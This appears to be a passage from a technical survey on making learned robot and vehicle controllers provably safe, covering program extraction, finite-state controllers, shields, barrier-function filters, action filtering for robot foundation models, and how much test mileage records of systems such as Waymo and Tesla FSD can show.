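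The fallback prevented every violation in these tests. It intervened in 65 of five million decisions for the pendulum and in about 2 per cent of decisions for the oscillator, where roughly a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary.

The fallback is also quick to replace when the plant changes. After Zhu and colleagues made the cart's pole 15 centimetres longer, a network trained on the old pole failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Finding a new verified program took four minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25.

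The guarantee covers only safety. It doesn't ensure that a robot reaches its goal by a deadline, and it requires a known limit on disturbances, so it doesn't apply to the robot on the square. It also applies to a simplified model of the plant, because Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as sines with polynomials and approximate continuous motion with steps of 0.01 seconds.

Sun and Shoukry's comparisons left open whether the network is needed at all, but an experiment by Zhu and colleagues bears on this. They limited the pendulum's control action to between $-1$ and $1$ and tried to train a linear program's two coefficients directly, by reinforcement learning and by random search, but failed despite a lot of tuning. With a trained network to imitate, they quickly found a safe linear program. This is only one task, and more tuning might have worked, but the result supports the idea that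 a network can provide useful actions that are hard to find without it.

Extraction can also alternate with training. Verma and colleagues published a method in 2019 that combines the current program with a network, improves the combination by gradient descent, and then looks for a new program that imitates the result. Anderson and colleagues adapted this cycle in 2020 so that each new program comes with a safety proof and can protect the plant while training continues.

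### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the angle is above 3 degrees, and ends in an action. Each endpoint corresponds to a box of states that share one action, so a tree is like NNSynth's table with cells of different sizes. The boxes can be large where the same action works everywhere and small where the right action is sensitive to the state. If the plant's equations are simple within each box, a solver can check the closed loop box by box.

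The best-known extraction method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It uses DAgger to train a decision tree, with a trained network as the expert, but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. VIPER estimates this harm as the gap between the future rewards the network predicts for its best and worst actions. A small tree has few splits, so they should be used for states such as being beside a staircase, where one wrong action can end the run, rather than for open space, where nearly any action may do.

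Bastani and colleagues extracted decision trees from trained networks and proved that one never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a cart-pole stable. Each tree completely replaces its network, so the controller they verified is the one that runs.

### Finite-state controllers

The forms described so far assume that the controller can observe the whole state. A robot with a short-range sensor can't, and it may have to remember what it saw earlier. A recurrent neural network stores this memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as input to the next. These numbers can vary continuously, so it is hard to list everything the network might do.

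In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) limit this memory to at most $3^B$ states by adding a component that compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers and rounds each to $-1$, 0 or 1. They then run the modified network and record which memory states occur, how they follow one another, and how likely each action is. The result is a finite-state controller, a table that gives action probabilities and the next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation.

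If the plant also has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, combining it with this controller leaves no actions to choose. A program called a model checker can then solve linear equations to calculate the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, even one with no time horizon. If the probability is too low, the model checker also identifies the states that cause this.

Carr and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a robot that must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. It starts in one of three places, each equally likely, that look identical to it. The training data contain one successful route from each place: "up", "down", and "up, then down". One cycle goes as follows:

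1. Extract a controller with a single memory state. In the example, it always goes up.
2. Check it. It reaches the goal from only one of the three places, so it succeeds with probability 1/3.
3. Look at the states where it fails, and measure how random its actions are there. The measure, called entropy, is 0 for a fixed choice and 1 for a coin toss.
4. If the entropy is above a threshold, here 0.5, collect more training data that start from those states, and retrain the network. If it is below, extract a controller with more memory.

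The entropy is 0 in this case, so the next controller gets a second memory state. This controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

The entropy rule is a rule of thumb. In the three training routes, the robot goes up twice and down twice from places that look the same. A controller with one memory state that copied those proportions would choose up or down with equal probability and have an entropy of 1. Under the rule, the remedy would be more data, although the controller actually lacks memory.

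The table shows some of the results on grids. In the navigation task, the robot must reach a goal without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. In the slippery task, the robot sometimes slides sideways, and it must keep returning to two places forever without hitting an obstacle. The existing solver, PRISM-POMDP, does not use a neural network.

| Task and grid | States in the checked model | Success, existing solver | Success, extracted controller | Time for extraction |
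|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 160 s |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 | 312 s |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 | 17 hours |
| Slippery, 4 × 4 | 460 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 180 s |
| Slippery, 20 × 20 | 11,980 | out of memory | 0.99 | 40 minutes |

On the 5 × 5 navigation grid, model checking took 2 of the 312 seconds, and training the network took most of the rest. Adding memory states helped up to about six to eight and made little difference after that. For the largest grids, Carr and colleagues trained the network on a 10 × 10 grid, which worked because the robot sees only its immediate surroundings.

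They describe the extracted controllers as within 2 per cent of the optimum, but this isn't true of all their results. On the small slippery grid, the controller fell 10 percentage points short of the solver's. Adding the state of the formula's automaton during training halved the gap. (The value for the 10 × 10 navigation grid is also uncertain. The 2021 paper gives 0.85, while Carr, Jansen and Topcu, in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, give 0.90 with exactly the same running time.)

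The worst result came from a simulated Mars rover that can test rocks before drilling them. In one version, the extracted controller earned a reward of 15.00, compared with 19.23 for an existing solver. The cause was the training data, which came from an expert that could see the whole state, including which rocks were good. That expert never tested rocks, so a network that copied it would not learn to test them either. Carr and colleagues had to force some tests into the data to get even this result.

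Rounding the memory changes the network's behaviour, and Carr and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the original network. To keep the guarantee, the system has to run the finite-state controller instead. The high success rates are also little evidence of how well the method would work for robots with continuous states, for which an engineer would first need a sound finite model.

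### Chaining verified networks

An engineer can also leave the networks as they are and verify how they work in sequence. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) assume that the engineer has one trained network for steering the robot towards each region of interest. Given a new task, they look for an order in which to use the networks.

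The task must be one that a finite run can complete, such as "visit A and then B, and avoid the obstacles until then". As in GenZ-LTL, the automaton splits the task into legs of the form "reach this, avoid that". The search goes through the automaton like this:

1. Take the set of permitted starting states and a network whose region would complete the next leg.
2. Compute the reachable set after each step under that network.
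3. Accept the leg if every set stays clear of the forbidden regions until one lies entirely inside the target region.
4. Use that last set as the starting set for the next leg. If a leg fails, go back and try another network or another path through the automaton.

The fourth step turns the separate proofs into a proof of the whole task. The second network has to work from every state in which the first might leave the robot, so an average success rate isn't enough. Suppose the second network succeeds from three quarters of region A and fails from the rest, an average success rate of 75 per cent. If the first network always gets the robot to region A, but always to the quarter where the second fails, the whole task fails every time.

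Guarantees that hold for every starting state can be combined by multiplying their probabilities. If each of a task's three legs succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state where it may begin, the whole task succeeds with probability at least $0.99^3$, or about 0.97.

Wang and colleagues first experimented on a simulated drone with known linear dynamics and no noise. In one task, the drone could visit either of two regions. They had trained the network for the first region on only 100 examples, instead of the usual 16,000, and couldn't show that the drone would ever get there. The search then moved on to the network for the second region, and they proved that the drone would arrive in six steps.

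The search failed on another task, which required the drone to visit region 1 before region 2. On the way to region 1, one of the computed sets lay entirely inside region 2. The computed set always contains the true one, so the drone was certain to enter region 2 too early. Chaining the networks in a different order can't produce a detour that none of them has learned.

### Adding noise and an unknown plant

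Wang, Chen and colleagues extended the method to plants with bounded noise for which the engineer has only a simulator, in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023). To estimate each reachable set, they draw 600,000 states from the previous set and simulate one step from each. They then find the smallest convex shape that contains the results and enlarge it by a margin of 0.03. Each estimate contains the true set with probability at least 0.9996.

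In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. It started in a square 0.1 wide, with its heading known to within 0.02 radians. The search found a plan that uses one network for 7 steps and another for 26. The probability that all 33 estimated sets are large enough is at least

$$0.9996^{33}\approx 0.987.$$

The missing 1.3 per cent is the chance that the sampling produced a set that was too small, not a failure rate of 13 in every 1,000 runs. If all the sets are large enough, every run in the simulator succeeds, but if one isn't, the calculation gives no limit on how often the robot fails. Wang, Chen and colleagues set out to satisfy the task "with probability one", but their theorem provides only this lower bound.

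Reducing the number of samples from 600,000 to 50,000 cut the analysis time from 66 seconds to 12, but the margin had to increase from 0.03 to 0.1. The enlarged sets then touched the obstacles, and the proof of the second leg failed even though the networks were the same.

They also tested a 43-step plan on a real robot, which completed the task from all 11 chosen starting positions. Some of its paths strayed slightly outside the computed sets, so the simulator was already a little inaccurate. When they put oil on one wheel, the robot left the sets and hit an obstacle.

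Both papers verify the same networks that they run, so Sun and Shoukry's objection to using a trained network directly doesn't apply. But the proof fixes the order of the networks and how long each one runs, and it holds only for the given starting set. The method uses the networks without changing them, so whether a suitable chain exists is partly luck. Sun and Shoukry's 2022 library of networks depends less on luck because they constrain the networks during training to fit the model that their planner uses.

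### From a verified table back to a network

A verified table may be too large for the memory of a small onboard chip, so engineers sometimes train a network to replace it. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems did this with tables of hundreds of gigabytes. Because such a network only approximates the table, it may choose a wrong action in some states.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, solve this by running the trained network on each of the table's finitely many states and comparing its action with those the table allows. Wherever the network's action isn't allowed, they store an allowed one in a short list of exceptions. The controller checks the list first and uses the network if the state isn't there. The table's guarantee applies to this combination of list and network, provided the controller rounds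 the measured state to a grid point before running the network, as was done in the check.

The table usually allows several actions in a state, which makes the network's task easier. But the allowed actions may lie on both sides of a forbidden one, as in the earlier example of averaged turns. Majumdar and colleagues therefore train the network to score every possible action and use the highest-scoring one, so it can select an action from either side instead of averaging them.

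The network can pick any action the table allows in each state and still reach the goal. The algorithm builds the table backwards from the goal in rounds, and it allows an action in a newly added state only if every possible next state was added in an earlier round. Each allowed action therefore brings the system at least one round closer to the goal. If the table also allowed actions that only kept the system safe, a network could choose them forever and never reach the goal.

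Compression reduced the controller's memory use by a factor of about 7,000 on average and 32,000 at best. Majumdar and colleagues also compress the finite model itself, so that the algorithm that builds the table needs less memory. For each state and action, a network predicts a box containing the possible next states. The researchers measure the network's largest error over all state-action pairs and enlarge every box by that amount. The enlarged boxes contain every real transition, but one bad prediction makes all of them larger. A second version stores the pairs whose predicted boxes are too small in a list of exceptions, which takes more memory but keeps the other boxes tight.

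These results apply to plants with bounded disturbances, where an action is either allowed or not. The robot on the square succeeds only with some probability, so it has no such list of allowed actions. An engineer could still recheck a network that copies NNSynth's table by running the backward recursion with the network's action at the centre of each cell. If the resulting success probability is too low, the engineer can restore the table's actions in the cells where the network does worst and run the check again.

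## Can the network keep control if each action is checked first?

A trained network can stay in control of the plant if a second program, called a shield, checks each of its actions and replaces the dangerous ones. The extracted programs that Zhu and colleagues used as a fallback served as shields for one family of plants. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a general method for building a shield from a temporal-logic formula and a rough model of the plant. The method treats the network as a black box, so the network's size doesn't affect the proof.

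### Why checking the next state is not enough

A check that predicts the next state and blocks any action that leads to a collision there can still allow an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and receives a new action from the network once a second. It needs 40 metres to stop. If the network selects coasting at 45 metres from the wall, the action passes the check because the car won't have hit anything one second later. But by then the car will be only 25 metres from the wall, so it will crash whatever the network does next.

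The check must establish that the next state still leaves a way to stay safe, which here means that the car can still stop before the wall. Coasting when the car is 45 metres from the wall fails this test. Full braking passes, because it leaves the car 27.5 metres from the wall at 15 metres per second, and the car needs only 22.5 metres to stop from that speed.

### Finding the safe states by elimination

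For a car on a straight road, the stopping distance tells us which states are safe. For a finite model in general, a computer can find them by elimination. Let $S_0$ contain every state that doesn't itself violate the formula. Each round keeps only the states from which some action is sure to lead back into the current set:

$$S_{k+1}=\{x\in S_k:\ \text{for some action } u,\ \text{every possible next state lies in } S_k\}.$$

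When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is a fixed point. From any state in it, the controller can stay in it forever.

For example, suppose a cart rolls along a row of cells towards a wall at 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, within those limits. The cart then moves forward at the new speed and crashes if there are too few free cells ahead. The table shows what happens to each state.

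| Free cells ahead | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | removed in round 1 |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | removed in round 2 |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

With two free cells and a speed of 3, the cart can avoid a crash for one step by braking to speed 2. It then has no free cells left, and every action crashes it. Checking only the next state would miss this. The third round removes nothing, so the computation ends.

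At run time, the shield only has to look up the next states. With three free cells and a speed of 2, the network may keep the speed or slow down, but the shield blocks acceleration. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues replace a blocked action with the closest safe one, which here means keeping the speed at 2. Their shields override the network only when some disturbance could otherwise push the plant out of the safe set.

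Accounting for every possible next state can make a shield very cautious. Suppose that braking sometimes fails on ice and leaves the cart's speed unchanged. The computation has to allow for a failure at every step, so it eventually removes every state in which the cart is moving, and the shield never lets a parked cart start.

### What the model has to contain

The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller learns to heat a 100-litre water tank efficiently, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6, and from closing when it holds less than 4, because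 three seconds of outflow can remove 3. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the controller has to learn.

The guarantee holds only while the plant's behaviour stays within the model's assumptions. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank within three seconds.

The shield also needs reliable measurements. In another experiment, a network played the submarine game Seaquest from images of the screen. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but it got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A robot with only a camera can't do this, so its designer must find another way to measure the quantities in the formula.

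### Training behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues also use shields during training, when a network makes its worst mistakes. In a simulated driving task, a network with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing when training ended. The shield took two seconds to compute. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the network's performance.

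If training penalises a blocked action, the network will tend to avoid it, but this isn't guaranteed. If training instead credits the action with the reward that its replacement earned, the network has no reason to stop choosing it. The network driving the cart could choose to accelerate at every step and still get a perfect score, because the shield would brake before the wall. Without the shield, the cart would crash. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

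Penalties can also make a learner worse at its task. In one grid experiment, which used a table of estimated rewards instead of a network, the learner found the best path only when it offered the shield three ranked choices at each step and wasn't penalised for blocked actions.

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) applied shielding to larger systems in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield consists of simple linear controllers and a schedule that selects one for every 100 steps. They prove that the plant stays safe under this schedule if the noise at each step is below a limit. The limit is higher than the plant's real noise, and the network can use the difference to depart from the linear controller's actions. For example, if the limit is 0.015 and the real noise is at most 0.005, the network may move the next state up to 0.01 away from where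 the linear controller would have put it. The shield also allows any action that is sure to bring the plant back to its starting region.

The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the shielded network's reward as a multiple of the other controllers' rewards.

| System | State variables | Violations in training, no shield | Reward relative to unshielded network | Reward relative to linear controllers |
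|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,437 | 2.65 | 8.59 |
| Drone in wind | 6 | 864,467 | 3.35 | 4.54 |
| Car platoon | 15 | 69 | 1.83 | 30.58 |
| Four cart-poles | 16 | 3,529 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| Four car platoons | 60 | 1,863 | 0.60 | 15.94 |
| Eight helicopters | 224 | 1,388 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

With the shield, training caused no violations in any system. The shielded network also earned more reward than the unshielded one in 19 of the 23 systems for which Xiong and Jagannathan list rewards, so a shield doesn't have to reduce performance. In the other four, it earned between 24 and 40 per cent less. The shielded network always outperformed the linear controllers alone, which is a good reason to keep the network in control.

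The largest verified system has 896 state variables, and verifying it took about 49 minutes on average. That is far too many variables for a grid, but the system combines 32 helicopter models with 28 variables each. The method also requires linear dynamics and bounded noise, and the proofs cover 500 or 1,000 steps.

A shield overrides a network more often when the network is poorly suited to its task. For example, the fallback programs of Zhu and colleagues overrode the oscillator's network far more often than the pendulum's.

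### When the rules change during a run

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, so its safety formula keeps changing. Corsi and colleagues divide the area around the robot into as many as 400 cells on their coarsest grid, any of which may contain an obstacle. They compute one shield for each cell in advance and combine the shields for the occupied cells at run time, which avoids computing a separate shield for each of up to $2^{400}$ combinations of occupied cells.

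The combined shield allows only the actions that every individual shield allows. In some states this leaves no action, for example if one obstacle leaves the robot only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program then has to remove these states and repeat the elimination, but this is quicker than starting again because the individual shields have already ruled out many actions.

Preparation took 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 for the finest. Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times as fast as computing a new one. But the simulated robot moves every 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes a few seconds would be too slow for a real robot moving that often.

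To keep the robot safe from obstacles it hasn't seen yet, the shield also treats everything beyond the sensors' range as an obstacle. If a newly discovered obstacle leaves the new shield without a safe action, the robot keeps using the old shield until a new one has a safe action. The robots never collided in 70 random test problems per grid, as the proof implies, but they sometimes got stuck.

### Safe but never arriving

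A robot can get stuck without violating a safety formula. Every violation of such a formula happens at a definite step, so a shield can prevent it by blocking an action at that step or earlier. No single step violates "eventually reach the charger", because a robot that waits one step can still reach the charger later. A shield that allows every such wait therefore allows the robot to wait forever.

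For a safety formula, a controller that allows every safe choice is still safe. Corsi and colleagues point out that other formulas generally lack this property. A controller that waits 10 steps before driving to the charger satisfies "eventually reach the charger", and so does one that waits 1,000. But a controller that allows any of these waiting times can keep choosing a longer one and never reach the charger. In the office task of Manganaris and colleagues, an ordinary shield could keep the robot out of the occupied conference room, but it couldn't make the robot visit the break room.

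A time limit solves the problem. Suppose the robot is five moves from the charger and has 16 steps left. It can waste 11 steps, and after that the shield allows only moves towards the charger. The number of steps left becomes part of the state, and the elimination works as before.

Another option is a ranking function, a whole number that measures how far the robot still has to go and must fall at every step. The tables that Majumdar and colleagues compressed into networks follow this rule. The rule guarantees progress without a fixed deadline, but it never lets the robot wait. Allowing up to ten steps between reductions would give the network more freedom.

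An engineer can also supply a backup controller that can finish the task. The system then carries out the network's action only if the backup could still succeed from the resulting state.

### Filters for continuous actions

A control barrier function can do the same job for a continuous plant, with no need for cells. Given a valid barrier function $B$, whose proof is a separate matter, the filter picks the action closest to the network's choice $\pi(x)$ that meets the barrier condition:

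$$\min_u\ \|u-\pi(x)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\,\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha B(x)\geq 0.$$

For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the acceleration. The function $B=d-v^2/10$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With $\alpha=1$, the condition becomes

$$a\leq 5\left(\frac{B}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, the car may accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared when it is 80 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it may not accelerate at 60 metres, must brake at 2.5 or more at 50, and must brake fully at 40, so the filter takes over gradually. Using $B=d$ instead would repeat the mistake of checking only the next state, because the acceleration doesn't affect how fast $d$ is changing at that moment.

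These filters are fast enough to run at every step. But Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) note in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* that the filters typically need a plant in which the action enters linearly, as in the formula above, and a barrier function designed by hand for each type of specification.

### Sharing control when no state is safe

The robot on the square has unbounded noise, so the elimination would remove every state in the first round. A shield for this robot has to use probabilities, such as the success probability $Q_t(q,u)$ that NNSynth's backward recursion can compute for the network's action.

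Simply requiring this probability to be at least 0.9 doesn't guarantee 90 per cent success. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the best possible success rate is 1 or to one where it is 0.8. The average is 0.9, so the shield allows it. In the first state, the network may again choose an action worth only 0.9, and overall success drops to

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8=0.85.$$

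More losses can follow at later steps.

Limiting the loss at each step also limits the total loss. If the shield replaces the network's action with the best one whenever the network's is more than 0.3 percentage points worse, the total loss over 16 steps is at most 4.8 points. The network could then control the robot wherever its actions are nearly as good as the table's. Sun and Shoukry instead use the table at every step. The calculation applies to the finite model, so its result carries over to the continuous plant only as well as NNSynth's own success rates do.

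### Large robot models

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "find an alarm clock" and output robot actions. They are far too big for the tools that prove small networks correct. But many of them assign a probability to each action on a short list, which makes them easy to filter. If a model gives "forward" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.1, and moving forward would take the robot into a forbidden room, the filter sets the probability of "forward" to zero and scales the others up to 0.67 and 0.33.

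In *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) introduced such a filter, SafeDec, which enforces STL formulas such as "always stay out of these regions". Its strict version removes every action whose predicted next state violates the formula. A softer version only makes such actions less likely. According to *SafeDec*, the 2026 version of the work, strict filtering is very reliable but sometimes reduces task success, and the softer version better balances reliability and task success.

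SafeDec predicts only one step ahead. This is enough to avoid regions if the robot can stop or turn on the spot, because it then always has a safe action. It isn't enough to satisfy a formula with a deadline.

Yüksel and Aksaray handle deadlines with a backup controller. For each action on the model's list, they simulate taking that action and then following the backup controller until the deadline. If the simulated run satisfies the formula, the action stays on the list. One run per action is enough because the robot model has no randomness.

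They tested this in a simulated house with three models that choose from a list of actions in the same way. The robot had to find a laptop, visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. They trained two backup controllers by reinforcement learning, using methods called funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot found the laptop.

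| Model | No filter | Funnel backup | TGPO backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, trained by imitation | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer, trained by reinforcement | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe, trained by both | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

Every run violated the formula without the filter and satisfied it with the filter. The unfiltered models had never received the formula, and the filtered runs had to succeed because the simulated robot moved exactly as the filter predicted. The drop in performance on the main task is therefore more informative than the change from 0 to 100 per cent. The drop ranged from 1 to 22.5 percentage points and was largest for SPOC, probably because the filter pushed the robot into states that SPOC's demonstrations didn't cover. The choice of backup controller also matters. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that fewer of the model's actions left the TGPO controller able to complete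 the task, so the filter had to block more of them.

The guarantee requires a map of the walls and of all the regions in the formula. If the real robot drifts from its predicted path, it may have no action left that satisfies the formula. The robot then follows the backup controller, without a guarantee.

Filtering is much less reliable when the robot must also handle objects and no one has specified the danger zones in advance. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested models on picking up, finding and fetching objects in simulated homes. They compared an adaptation of SafeDec's softer version with their own method, VICS-G. VICS-G steps in mainly when the model is about to repeat a move that failed or led to a collision. It then scores the model's most likely actions by the probability the model gives each one, the safety of the next move and a rough estimate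 of what will still be possible afterwards.

| Task and model | Success: no filter | Success: SafeDec type | Success: VICS-G | Violations: no filter | Violations: SafeDec type | Violations: VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 89% | 78% | 89% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 93% | 85% | 93% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Find, standard | 78% | 68% | 76% | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
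| Find, safety-trained | 85% | 82% | 85% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fetch, standard | 49% | 31% | 51% | 11.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57% | 37% | 56% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The violation counts are averages per run. The SafeDec-type filter prevented more violations than VICS-G, but it also made the robot fail more often and ended runs earlier, which leaves less time for violations. VICS-G kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the unfiltered model's, but many violations remained. Adding its estimate of the future reduced violations in five of the six settings, but in the "find" task with the standard model it increased them and lowered success by 3 points, so it isn't clear how much the estimate contributes.

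Nguyen and colleagues also tried a more direct look-ahead on the fetching task. At most once per run, the program simulated four continuations for each of up to three actions and chose the action most likely to finish the task without a violation. The share of runs that finished the task without a violation rose from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent (48 to 52 of 172), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

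## When is testing enough, and what does a proof leave out?

Some learned controllers are already in use without a proof about the network or a shield computed from a formula. Their operators rely on tests, simple limits that switch the network off, or a person who can take over. These systems are the most direct challenge to Sun and Shoukry's claim that a trained network can't serve as a controller.

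### Three systems in use

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned a small satellite called InnoCube to a chosen orientation. According to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), this was the first successful test of an AI attitude controller in orbit. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. The network sets the torques of three reaction wheels once a second, and the wheels turn the satellite by spinning the opposite way.

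Besides the simulations, there is a "Safety Cage", a separate program on the satellite that switches the network off if, for example, the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second. Unsupervised experiments could last no more than 15 minutes. The Safety Cage doesn't look ahead as a shield does, and doesn't need to, because InnoCube still collects enough solar power when it tumbles freely. In a series of seven manoeuvres, the network pointed the satellite to within 1 degree of its target every time. The satellite's existing controller did so three times, although its designers hadn't aimed for high accuracy.

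Tesla's FSD Supervised uses neural networks to steer, brake and accelerate a car while the driver watches. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs itself and also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Nearly 40,000 cars then drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". But RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* points out that a car with this system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

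The mileages Waymo lists for its driverless taxis in five US areas add up to 271 million miles by June 2026. Over that distance, the company counts 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had, a 95 per cent reduction (about 3 crashes instead of 58). Waymo also puts its driving system through a safety review that goes beyond performance data.

### How much a clean record shows

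Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record is good evidence against so high a $p$. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore,

$$p\leq 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a success rate of 99.9 per cent, an engineer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,740.

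A computer can quickly simulate 100,000 runs of the robot on the square. NNSynth's guarantee is an average over starting states, and these runs estimate that average. If 96 per cent of them succeed, the margin of error is about 0.12 percentage points, whereas the margin in Sun and Shoukry's theorem came to 476 at their grid size. Simulation is therefore the better choice for anyone who trusts the simulator and needs only an average.

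By the same arithmetic, Waymo's three crashes in 271 million miles put its underlying rate below one per 35 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo's comparison implies a human rate of about one per 4.7 million miles. Cars using FSD Supervised covered 24 million kilometres without a relevant incident, which puts the rate below one per 8 million kilometres, but this is a rate for the car and its driver together. A thousand test runs without a failure would only put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent per run.

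Testing becomes impractical as the allowed failure rate falls. Aviation engineers usually require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### When a clean record misleads

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions match those of real use, and that nothing has changed since the trials. It also bounds only the kind of failure that the testers counted.

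Waymo's record illustrates the last point. In December 2025, the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus was still showing its stop signals, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining such incidents in Austin, including one on 12 January, a month after the recall report. A car that sets off too early breaks the rule even if nobody gets hurt, so a count of serious crashes doesn't include the violation. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still violate a basic temporal specification.

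Rare states are a problem because tests seldom include them. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 trips, 2,995 test trips have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. But 3,067 cars that each make 20 trips a day would together encounter it about four times a week. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo reported in May 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Floods also break the assumption that trips are independent, since one storm can put many cars in the same danger on the same evening.

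Failure rates in testing don't predict failure rates in use when an adversary can choose the inputs. A pattern of stickers that makes a car misread a sign may never occur by chance in a billion miles, but someone who knows about it can put it on a sign tomorrow.

Changes of place and software have a similar effect. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, is assessing FSD Supervised separately, "particularly in Finnish conditions". RDW tested the system in extreme weather, but the 24 million kilometres were all driven after the approval in April and probably include little or no winter driving. Strictly speaking, a software update also resets the count of kilometres, unless there is evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

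Prebet and colleagues trained a car-following network that passed its 1,000 test runs but was still unsafe, because its crashes began in states the test runs rarely or never reached.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification looks for such states deliberately. Instead of drawing trials at random, a program uses the robustness score from signal temporal logic to steer towards a violation. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a common version called simulated annealing:

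1. Pick a random input, such as a starting state or a sequence of disturbances, simulate the closed loop and compute the score.
2. Change the input slightly and simulate again.
3. If the new score is lower, keep the new input. If it is higher by $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
4. Lower the "temperature" $T$ and repeat until the score is negative, which means a violation, or the budget runs out.

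The third step lets the search climb out of a dip that doesn't lead to a violation. At $T=0.1$, an input that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 has a 37 per cent chance of being kept. At $T=0.01$, the chance is almost zero.

A search guided by the score can need far fewer runs than random testing. Suppose a controller fails only from starting positions between 0.700 and 0.701 on a line of length 1. A thousand random trials have a 37 per cent chance of missing that range. If the score falls steadily towards the failing range from both sides, a search that keeps narrowing the interval will find it in fewer than 20 runs. But if the score is the same everywhere outside the failing range, the search does no better than random testing.

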